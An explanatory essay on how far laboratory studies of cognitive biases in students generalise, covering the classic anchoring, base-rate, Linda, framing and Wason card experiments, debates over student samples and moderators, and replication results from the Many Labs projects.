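# How far laboratory studies of cognitive biases in students apply to real-world reasoning

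## What were the classic experiments, and who took part in them?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. Psychologists began to catalogue these departures in the 1960s and 1970s. They usually gave people short written problems and compared the answers with those prescribed by logic, statistics or economic theory. The best-known work came from two Israeli psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people handle uncertain questions with heuristics, mental shortcuts that are often useful but sometimes produce a bias. Their findings spread from psychology into economics, medicine, law and public policy, and Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002.

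Most of those findings began with university students who answered questions on paper, often with nothing depending on the answer. This raises the question of external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Internal validity, by contrast, is how well an experiment shows that its manipulation caused the difference it found. An experimenter who randomly gives 300 students one of two wordings can establish that the wording changed their choices, but still know little about how pensioners or surgeons would choose.

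### What counts as an error

Calling an answer biased requires a standard to judge it by, and some standards are firmer than others. Among the firmest are the rules that relate probabilities to one another. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out that probability theory rarely determines the correct probability of a single event, because people with different knowledge may reasonably disagree. It does restrict which probabilities are consistent with each other. "A and B" can never be more probable than "A", so a person who rates it as more probable has made an error, whatever that person believes about A and B.

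One standard for choices is consistency, meaning that a person's preference should not reverse when the same options are reworded. Economists also use expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. This standard is easier to dispute. Loss aversion, or weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, departs from the usual economic model, but a loss-averse person need not have any facts wrong. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues made this distinction in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), a study of how payment affects biases, by keeping only tasks with an objectively correct answer.

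Even with the standard settled, an experiment may show that a bias exists without showing how large it is or how many people have it. The classic papers differ a good deal in which of these a reader can work out.

### Estimating and judging probabilities

Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked about a quantity such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. The wheel was rigged to stop only at 10 or 65, as Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

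Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect, although Tversky and Kahneman do not state in the 1974 article how large the payoffs were. They also do not state there who took part or how many; Kahneman's book identifies the participants as students at the University of Oregon. The article gives only medians, which show how far the typical estimate moved but not what share of people the wheel influenced. In a second demonstration in the same article, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, but not nearly far enough. The article does not give the size of these groups either.

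Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 example, participants read personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By the rules of probability, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first condition, but participants in both conditions gave nearly the same answers. For a man called Dick, whose sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, both groups put the probability at one half. With no sketch, they used the proportions correctly. The article does not report how many people took part or who they were.

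The mammography problem is now the more familiar illustration. In the wording that Enke and colleagues used, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% probability of testing positive, and a woman without it has a 9.6% probability. Participants must estimate the probability that a 40-year-old woman who tested positive in a routine screening has cancer.

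The easiest way to the answer is to imagine 1,000 women. Ten of them have cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 who do not have cancer, 9.6%, or about 95, test positive as well. That makes 103 positive results, of which eight belong to women with cancer, and 8 divided by 103 is about 7.8%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same calculation:

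P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.10304 ≈ 0.078

The test has raised the probability almost eightfold, but from a very low starting point.

People usually guess far too high. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), examined participants' written working and found a few recurring mistakes. Some people answer 80%, which is the probability of a positive test given cancer, not the probability of cancer given a positive test. Some subtract 9.6 from 80 and answer 70.4%. Both answers ignore the fact that only 1% of the women have the disease. Others answer too low because they multiply 1% by 80%, which gives 0.8%, the share of all screened women who both have cancer and test positive. The participants were 60 paid students at the University of Salzburg. When problems of this type gave the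 information as percentages, only about 16% of their answers followed Bayes' rule.

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the standard example, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia chose it. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, a heuristic by which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a type. Linda sounds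 like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit.

Textbooks repeat the 85% figure, but it is one of several in the paper. In a version with eight statements to rank, 89% of 88 students without statistical training ranked the conjunction above "bank teller", as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science. Tversky and Kahneman then tried to reduce the error. They suspected that some students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make the popular answer correct, so they asked 119 new students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale. 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The share fell to 57% of 75 participants when the plain option became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% of 60 when participants chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 prize.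 Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used the rating scale, it was 36%.

Tversky and Kahneman mention no payment for any of these groups. The fallacy appeared in every version, so the evidence that it exists is strong. The proportion of people who commit it is less certain, since it ranged from about a third to almost nine in ten within a single paper. Some later writers doubt that it is always a fallacy. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* (Lu, 2015) reviews more than thirty years of rival explanations, including misreadings of the question and Bayesian arguments that the popular answer is sometimes reasonable.

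That kind of misreading is less likely in two other problems from the 1983 paper, which have no character sketch. In 1980, 93 people who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper ranked the likelihood of possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg in the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. In the other problem, students chose a short sequence of colours to bet on, and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it is less likely to occur because it contains the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence,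 as did 62% of those who only imagined the prize.

### Choosing between options

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that an unusual Asian disease was expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain programme.

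The participants were students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who filled in short questionnaires in class. Tversky and Kahneman mention no payment for this problem, and it is hard to see how payment could have worked in a choice about imaginary lives. Each student saw only one wording, so we can't tell which students the wording swayed. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

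The choices between gambles come from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), which set out their alternative to expected utility theory. Students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States answered questions about imaginary money, with 64 to 141 people answering each one. In one question, 80% of 95 people chose a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds, roughly a month's income for a typical family, over an 80% chance of 4,000. In a companion question, both chances were a quarter as large, and 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

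Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they contradict expected utility theory, whatever value a person puts on the money. If u is that value and winning nothing counts as zero, preferring the certain sum means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring the 20% chance of the larger sum means that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Kahneman and Tversky reported that over half of the respondents broke the theory in this way. They called the extra weight people give to a sure outcome the certainty effect. When losses replaced gains, the preference reversed, and 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

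Two years later Tversky and Kahneman repeated the certainty test, telling students that one participant in ten, selected at random in advance, would play for real money. Of 77 students, 78% preferred a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Of another 81 students, only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. The pattern therefore held for stakes of this size.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The early evidence for it was less formal. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman pointed to people's reluctance to accept a fair bet on a coin toss, with equal sums to win or lose, but did not say how many people refuse.

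### Testing a rule

Wason's card task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, measures reasoning about an "if" sentence. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

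The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule does not concern consonants, and the 2 is irrelevant because an even number may have any letter behind it. Philip Johnson-Laird and Peter Wason, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Insight into a Reasoning Task* (1970), added up the choices of 128 people across several experiments. Of these people, 46% chose A and 2, 33% chose A alone, and only 4% chose A and 7.

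Most participants in such experiments were undergraduates, and the groups were small. One early experiment at University College London, which used the same vowel rule, had 24 participants, all paid undergraduate volunteers who had never seen a task of this type.

People make more errors on Wason's selection task than on any other classic task, and its standard for a correct answer is also the most disputed. Wason judged the choices by formal logic, under which only cards that could prove the rule false are useful. *Optimal data selection*, by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, treats participants as people gathering evidence under uncertainty, who want the cards likely to be most informative. If vowels and even numbers are both fairly rare, turning over the 2 is informative, and the most frequent choices are rational by this Bayesian standard.

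### Who takes part in psychological research

Like most psychologists at the time, Tversky, Kahneman and Wason used convenience samples, which consist of people who are easy to reach, such as students or members of an online panel. Students cost little to recruit, and many take part because an introductory psychology course requires it. In a representative sample, by contrast, researchers select participants, and often weight them, so that the sample resembles a whole population.

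*College Sophomores in the Laboratory* (David Sears, 1986) found that about three quarters of the articles in leading social psychology journals from the first half of the 1980s relied on undergraduates alone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Random is That?*, a team led by Richard Sherman found that students still made up 86% of the samples in one large social psychology journal in 1999 and 63% in another.

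In *The Neglected 95%* (2008), Jeffrey Arnett reported that 68% of the samples in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association between 2003 and 2007 came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which held about 12% of the world's population. Joseph Henrich and colleagues later called such societies WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. When Amber Thalmayer, Cecilia Toscanelli and Arnett repeated the count in 2021 for the years 2014 to 2018, the American share had fallen, mainly because more samples came from Western Europe and other English-speaking countries. The journals still drew their samples from countries with only about 11% of the world's population.

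These counts don't show a trend, because some are of articles and others of samples, and they come from different journals. They also cover psychology in general, mostly social psychology, rather than research on judgement. If anything, they understate how heavily the classic bias experiments relied on students. Apart from the high school students in the blackboard task and some university staff, nearly everyone in the tasks above was a university student. No single version of the main problems was given to more than about 160 people.

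### People, tasks and stakes

One doubt about the classic experiments therefore concerns their participants. Students are young, practised at tests and mostly from rich countries, and a sample of a few dozen may misrepresent how large or how common a bias is even among students. But Tversky and Kahneman also tested physicians, and reported similar errors.

A second doubt concerns the tasks. Researchers wrote the Linda, disease and four-card problems to pull intuition away from a rule, and everyday problems seldom take that form. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) themselves conceded part of this in *On the study of statistical intuitions*. They listed several complications in such studies, including the effect of a problem's content on whether people apply a rule they accept, and participants' tendency to interpret an experimenter's words by the ordinary conventions of conversation.

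The remaining doubt is about stakes. Economists have long suspected that people make these mistakes because being right earns them nothing. Enke and colleagues quote the economist Richard Thaler's summary of the objection: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Some early experimenters paid for good answers and found the same errors, but the largest prize in the paid problems described here was $45, and only one student in ten had a chance of winning it.

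## When does a result from one group of people hold for others?

Random assignment gives an experiment internal validity because it should make the groups much alike in age, ability and everything else, so a large gap between their answers must come from what the researcher changed. External validity depends on internal validity, because researchers must establish an effect in one group of people before they can extend it to others.

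External validity depends on more than the choice of participants. In *Students as Experimental Participants*, Druckman and Kam (2009) describe a case where the setting seems to have been a bigger problem than the sample. In experiments on political messages, participants usually have to watch whatever the researcher shows them, and their opinions often shift. When Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let participants choose whether to watch, the effects weakened considerably. A broader sample would not have revealed this if participants still had no choice. The mix of people is still the easiest part of the problem to analyse, because simple arithmetic shows what happens when it changes.

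### Three claims about a bias

An experiment may support the claim that a bias can occur, that it runs in a particular direction, or that it has a particular size or frequency in some population, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

One group of people is enough to show that a bias can occur. Students bet real money on the less likely sequence of die rolls, which shows that people can make this mistake even if later studies find that pensioners or surgeons don't.

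A claim about the direction of an effect is much easier to extend to other people than a claim about its size or frequency. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests that a high starting number raises estimates and a low one lowers them. This will also be true of other people, even if they react less strongly, unless they tend to react the opposite way. But the 20-point gap between the two median estimates could change depending on who answers. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), the political scientists Egami and Hartman separate "sign generalization", which concerns only the direction of an effect, from "effect generalization", which concerns its magnitude.

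Random assignment helps with effects, meaning differences between groups that researchers treated differently. Anchoring and framing experiments measure such differences. In the four-card task and the best-known version of the Linda problem, by contrast, everybody answers the same question, and the result is the percentage who get it wrong. Like the result of an opinion poll, that percentage depends on who is sampled. Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, recalls the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which reached Americans who owned a telephone or a car. They were richer and more Republican than the electorate, and the magazine wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. Similarly, the finding that 85% chose "feminist bank teller" describes undergraduates at one Canadian university. Druckman and Kam defend student samples for studying causal effects,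 but consider them unsuitable for estimating the average level of a trait in the general population.

### How the mix of people changes an average

A moderator is a characteristic of people or settings that makes an effect larger or smaller. If education moderates a bias, the average effect in a population depends on how many educated people it contains:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

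The shares add up to 1, and there is one term for every group that responds differently.

Take an invented example. Suppose that rewording a question changes the share of people who choose a certain option by 30 percentage points among graduates and by 10 points among everyone else, and that students respond as graduates do. An experiment with students alone will find an effect of about 30 points. In a population where 35% of people are graduates, the average effect is

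0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 10 = 10.5 + 6.5 = 17 points.

The student experiment correctly showed that the effect exists and in which direction, but it overstated the size by more than three quarters. Recruiting more students, even thirty thousand, would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong for the population.

Researchers can correct the average if their sample includes both groups. An online panel in which 70% of members are graduates would show an average of 24 points, but a researcher who knows each group's share of the population can reweight the answers to get 17. Reweighting can't correct a sample of only students, because it includes nobody from the other group whose answers could be given more weight.

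The direction of an effect can also fail to carry over. If the effect among non-graduates were 20 points the opposite way, the population average would be 0.35 × 30 − 0.65 × 20, or −2.5 points, and the student result would have the wrong sign. But if both groups showed an effect of 30 points, any mix of them would give 30. Student results can therefore hold for other people, however much the two groups differ, as long as the differences do not alter the effect.

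The same formula works for frequency if the effect in each group is replaced by the share of that group that shows the bias. But the size of the average effect doesn't determine how many people show the bias. An average framing effect of 30 percentage points could arise because 30% of people change their choice in the expected direction and nobody changes in the other, or because 40% change in the expected direction and 10% in the other. An experiment in which each person sees only one wording can't distinguish these cases.

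### The case for student samples

Druckman and Kam based their argument on this arithmetic. They simulated an experiment in which half of 200 people receive a persuasive message and the researcher then measures everyone's opinions. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of three samples, which differed in how settled people's opinions were beforehand.

In one set of simulations, the message moved everyone by 4 units, and all three samples produced the correct average. In another, it moved people with completely unsettled opinions by 5 units, and the effect shrank steadily to zero for people with firmly settled opinions. The three samples then produced very different averages.

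| Simulated sample | How settled opinions were | Average when everyone moves by 4 | Average when settled people move less | Estimated effect on unsettled people, once the analysis includes the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% unsettled, 10% settled | 4 | 4.5 | 5.01 |
| General population | Clustered around the midpoint | 4 | 2.5 | 5.00 |
| Party convention delegates | 10% unsettled, 90% settled | 4 | 0.5 | 4.99 |

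The final column shows the main point of their defence: even the lopsided student sample gave the correct answer once the researcher measured how settled each person's opinion was and let the effect vary with it. A student sample therefore misleads when the effect depends on a trait that the researcher has overlooked, or on one that hardly varies among students. Druckman and Kam add that a representative sample doesn't solve the problem of an overlooked trait. It would give the correct average of 2.5, but that figure would still be wrong for most people.

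They conclude that the burden of proof should lie with critics of student samples, who should name the trait that sets students apart and explain why it would change the effect. They think such cases are less common than critics suppose. In a 2006 American survey, for instance, students and other adults had similar averages on 12 of 16 political and media measures.

This is a useful discipline, since "they were only students" is not an argument by itself. But it works less well for cognitive biases than for political persuasion, partly because of the traits involved. According to Basil's summary of David Sears's 1986 critique, students may have a less settled sense of self, better than average cognitive skills and a greater readiness to comply with authority. Cognitive skill and schooling may well affect how prone people are to errors in probability, but schooling barely varies among undergraduates.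 A sample of undergraduates includes nobody who left school at 16, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how such people would respond, however good their statistical model is.

The simulations also assumed a very large effect. The spread of the simulated estimates implies that individual opinions had a standard deviation of about 1, so the message moved unsettled people by five standard deviations. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two. If the message instead moved unsettled people by half a standard deviation and settled people not at all, a study of 200 students, 10% of them settled, would typically misestimate the difference between the two groups by about 0.47 standard deviations, almost as much as the difference itself. A researcher would need about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with the 307 in the disease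 problem.

Researchers seldom know in advance which traits moderate an effect. Druckman and Kam discuss an experiment in which Alex Mintz and colleagues gave a counterterrorism decision to students and military officers, who chose differently. Mintz and colleagues suggested that expertise, age, accountability or gender might explain the gap. Druckman and Kam replied that a student sample might have revealed the same pattern if the researchers had modelled those traits. That is plausible for gender, but it is hard to see how it would work for military expertise. The officers' answers were also what drew attention to these traits. If critics of student samples must name the moderator before anyone has tested non-students, they often can't, because only such a test would reveal it. Druckman and Kam partly recognise this, since they also recommend running experiments on students and non-students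 side by side.

The evidence researchers need should probably depend on what they claim. They don't need a representative sample to say that a wording changed students' choices, but if they say that framing shifts "people's" choices by 50 points, they ought to show that this holds for the wider population.

### Experiments that test a theory

A more radical defence holds that many experiments need not resemble the world at all. The American psychologist Douglas Mook argued this in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He wrote that critics accuse experimenters of failing to generalise when the experimenters often did not intend to, and may instead have been testing a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory. An artificial finding may also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does.

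Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, makes the same case for psychology today. Cell biologists routinely study genetically identical mice raised in identical conditions, and nobody complains that the mice are unrepresentative. If a theory is right, its prediction should hold in the sample being studied. Sherman thinks much of the trouble comes from careless wording. A psychologist who finds that students rely more on stereotypes while counting backwards by thirteens should conclude that the data are consistent with a theory that predicts this result, not that "people stereotype more when they are under cognitive load".

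This defence is strong for the classic bias experiments that tested a universal theory. If expected utility theory is meant to describe how everybody chooses, then a few hundred students and staff who systematically violate it are enough to show that it does not, whatever their age, nationality or schooling. The same goes for the idea that human intuition follows the rules of probability. Sampling more broadly could show how often these theories fail, but it could not make them true of everyone.

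Mook also thought that an unusual sample sometimes strengthens a finding. The students who had taken several statistics courses and still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable seem to be an example, since if training doesn't prevent the error, untrained people should make it at least as often. Basil applies the same reasoning to unsystematic decisions in general. This inference assumes that the bias declines with education, which may not be true of some biases. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, cite a meta-analysis of nationally representative replications in which several effects, including some heuristics and biases, were stronger among younger, richer and better educated people.

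Mook's argument does not defend claims about how common a bias is, how large it is in the population, or how much harm it does. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, accepts that proofs of existence can be valuable but points out that a successful experiment disproves only the claim that the effect never happens. Such an experiment is not designed to measure how much of a real problem the effect causes. Inbar also quotes the psychologist William McGuire, who warned that a researcher with "sufficient stubbornness, stage management skills, resources, and stamina" can find some situation that confirms almost any prediction.

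Inbar's main example is stereotype threat, the idea that members of a negatively stereotyped group do worse on a test because they are anxious about confirming the stereotype. Hundreds of laboratory experiments supported it, and leading researchers cited it to the US Supreme Court as a reason why test scores understate some students' ability. But the effect was smaller in experiments that more closely resembled real high-stakes tests. One field study asked for demographic information after a real test instead of before it, which should have reduced the threat, but the gap in scores did not shrink as predicted.

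Researchers who study biases are often tempted to generalise too, because few people would care about base-rate neglect if it occurred only in questionnaires. It matters because a doctor might misread a mammogram, and Mook's defence of experiments that aren't meant to generalise doesn't justify applying the result to clinics. Whether a result from a written problem holds in a clinic depends on the situation as much as the people. That is why the psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted experimenters to sample situations as well as people, and why the economists Steven Levitt and John List questioned what laboratory games reveal about markets.

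### Expecting effects to vary

Druckman and Kam ask critics to show that an effect varies, but Bryan and colleagues want researchers to presume that it does. They write about behavioural interventions, such as letters or online lessons, that aim to change people's conduct without mandates or large payments. They complain that researchers test an intervention on whoever is available, report one average effect, and then treat a smaller average elsewhere as a failure of the original study.

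The company Opower told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Hunt Allcott, an economist, analysed 17 field experiments with about 600,000 households and found that the comparison cut energy use by about 2%. The programme then spread to another eight million households, and the average saving became markedly smaller. The early result is very unlikely to have been a fluke, because the experiments were rigorous and included so many households. But the communities that joined first were unusually prosperous and environmentally minded, and their larger homes had more energy use to cut, such as heating for swimming pools.

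These studies did not involve students or a laboratory, which makes them a better test of whether results from one group hold for others. The first estimate came from very large samples and real behaviour, but it still depended on the mix of people studied. Researchers could not have reweighted it with confidence from the start, because Allcott worked out the likely moderators by comparing the early sites with the later ones.

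Bryan and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure factors that might change the size of an effect from the beginning, and eventually to choose samples that vary in those factors. The National Study of Learning Mindsets did this. Its researchers drew a national probability sample of American public high schools and gave students a short online lesson teaching that intelligence can grow. They included extra schools with very low and very high achievement, where they expected weaker effects, to have enough data to compare them. The lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving students on average, but it worked only in schools where pupils' norms supported the message.

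Researchers rarely take such care. Bryan and colleagues cite a review of 154 studies of nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented. The researchers used convenience samples in 98% of the experiments, and only 18% of the studies reported even minimal information about characteristics that might alter the effect. These figures suggest that researchers usually lack the data to do what Druckman and Kam describe, which is to measure the relevant trait and model its influence.

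The two sides still agree that a single average is a poor summary when an effect varies, even if the average comes from a representative sample. Bryan and colleagues describe an imaginary intervention that helps more than half the population but has an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations, which many researchers would dismiss. Both sides also accept that early studies may use convenience samples. They disagree about what to assume until other groups are tested. For claims about the size of an effect, Bryan and colleagues have the stronger argument, because assuming that an effect is the same in every group is itself a claim about people nobody has tested.

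Bryan and colleagues estimate that a brief survey experiment on a probability sample can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and an experiment on real behaviour in a high-quality sample can cost millions. Sherman objects that the number of possible moderators is practically infinite, so a researcher who tests a finding on one more population gives up the chance to test another measure or condition. Researchers could also use "it must vary" to excuse every failure to replicate a result. To guard against this, Bryan and colleagues ask researchers to specify their analyses in advance and control for the number of comparisons they make. Without such precautions, a moderator proposed after a disappointing result is only a guess.

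### Stating the limits in advance

An easier remedy is for researchers to state whom they think their findings apply to. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical article in psychology include a short statement that names the target population and justifies the belief that the sample represents it. Researchers might report in a methods section that participants came from the subject pool at the University of Illinois, but hardly any psychologist wants to draw conclusions only about that pool. In the COG statement, they would have to specify whether they expect the finding to hold for students there, students anywhere, or all adults.

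The statement also covers the materials, the procedure and the historical moment. For each, the researchers say which features they think another team must keep to get the same result. Simons and colleagues ask only for limits that are already known, limits closely tied to the subject of the study, and limits that experts would consider important even without a test. This largely answers Sherman's complaint that an honest statement would have to list infinitely many limits.

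To show how it would work, they wrote statements for their own earlier studies. In one of these, Stephen Lindsay and colleagues had led undergraduates to "remember" a childhood prank that never happened, and more students did so when they were given a class photograph. In the new statement, the researchers warn readers not to use the percentage of students with false memories to predict how often people would falsely remember sexual abuse. They do predict that, for similar events, a photograph that helps people imagine the scene will generally raise the rate. In a similar statement for the disease problem, researchers might have predicted that other adults would also take more risks when they read about deaths, but not that the gap would again be 50 points.

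Statements about which people and conditions a finding should hold for could settle some arguments about replications. A direct replication keeps the original materials and procedure, but researchers often disagree afterwards about whether a change was important. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues for settling this beforehand. If the original researchers claimed that an effect holds for all adults, they cannot later dismiss a failed replication among pensioners because of the participants' age. The statement is still a prediction, though, and researchers can be wrong about which features are important.

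Journals have taken up the idea to some extent. *Psychological Science* tells authors in its *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines* (2024) to discuss the limitations of their research, including constraints on generality, and Sherman reports that some journals require a statement. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 empirical articles published in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found that authors had become markedly more restrained in their conclusions, which is a broader measure than whether an article includes a formal constraints-on-generality statement. Sample sizes also improved, but the participants' geographic, economic and cultural variety improved little, and many articles still left out basic facts about them.

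## How do small samples affect the reported size of a bias?

Published studies with small samples tend to overestimate the size of a bias. A small study can err in either direction, but overestimates are more likely to be published, because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small study can reach significance only if it happens to find a large effect. When researchers repeated well-known psychology experiments on many more people, they often found much weaker effects, or none, which is partly why samples in the field have grown.

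### Why significant results exaggerate

Psychologists often express the size of a difference, or effect size, as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A d of 0.3 means the averages are three tenths of a standard deviation apart.

Suppose that a bias has a true d of 0.3 and a researcher tests it on two groups of 20 people. The estimate will miss the truth by chance, and the standard error, the typical size of the miss, is about

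√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32,

which is larger than the effect itself. By convention a result is significant if a gap that big, in either direction, would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect at all. With 20 people per group, the estimate has to exceed about 0.64, or roughly two standard errors. A true effect of 0.3 will clear that bar only about 15% of the time. This is the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

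If 100 teams ran the experiment, about 15 would get a significant result in the right direction. Each would report an effect more than double the true one, and the reported effects would average about 0.8. If the other 85 teams never published, readers would see 15 consistent studies that all badly overstated the effect.

The exaggeration shrinks as the groups get larger. For the same true effect of 0.3:

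| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 32% | 0.53 |
| 175 | 0.21 | 80% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | over 99% | 0.30 |

Small samples alone don't distort the average, since all 100 results would average close to 0.3. The distortion comes from selecting among those results. Researchers can add to it by trying several analyses and reporting whichever one shows an effect, which also leads them to report some effects that don't exist.

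The pattern appears even in leading journals. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 13 of them, and the average effect was about half its original size. According to a later summary by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, the effects that failed to replicate averaged roughly zero, while those that replicated averaged about 75% of their original size. The average therefore fell by half both because some findings were probably false and because the real effects had been exaggerated.

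### The Many Labs projects

Two large collaborations tested how far such problems extend and whether results depend on where researchers recruit participants. In the earlier one, *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), 36 samples totalling 6,344 people completed the same short set of tasks in a web browser. Twenty-seven samples did so in a laboratory and nine online, and 25 of the 36 were American. The tasks covered 13 published effects, of which ten replicated consistently and one weakly. The two clear failures both involved priming, in which a cue that people barely notice supposedly changes their attitudes. Photographs containing an American flag did not make Americans more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes did not increase support for the existing social system.

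*Many Labs 2* tried to replicate 28 effects with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each sample did about half of the tasks, so a typical effect had around 7,000 participants. The researchers asked the original authors for materials and advice, and had their methods peer-reviewed before collecting data. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 15 of the 28. The median effect size (d) was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

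This large fall doesn't mean that the typical cognitive bias is a quarter as strong as textbooks suggest, because the medians include effects that disappeared entirely, and many of the 28 effects were not biases in judgement or choice. One, for example, was that copying out a story about an unethical act makes people want cleaning products. Klein and colleagues also did not select the effects at random, so the 54% is not a reliable estimate of the replication rate for psychology, let alone for research on biases.

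### The results for judgement and decisions

The tasks closest to the classic bias experiments did quite differently from one another.

| Effect | Project | Original d | Replication d | People in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-is-better | 2018 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 7,646 |
| Gambler's fallacy about past rolls | 2014 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 5,942 |
| Sunk cost | 2014 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 6,330 |
| Anchoring (four questions) | 2014 | 0.93* | 1.17 to 2.42 | 5,284 to 5,627 |
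| Gain and loss framing (disease problem) | 2014 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 6,271 |
| Framing of a discount | 2018 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 7,228 |
| Number in a product's name | 2018 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 6,826 |
| Choosing versus rejecting | 2018 | 0.35 | −0.13 | 7,901 |
| Feelings and unlikely prizes | 2018 | 0.74 | −0.08 | 7,218 |

*The original anchoring figure is an average over 15 questions and comes from a different design. A negative d means the effect ran in the opposite direction.

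The less-is-better effect is the tendency to rate a cheaper gift as more generous if it is expensive for its type. Participants imagined receiving either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The original study had only 83 participants, but the effect was slightly larger in a replication with thousands. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect. For 80% power, a researcher would need 54 people to detect less-is-better at its replicated size and 19,626 to detect the influence of a number in a product's name.

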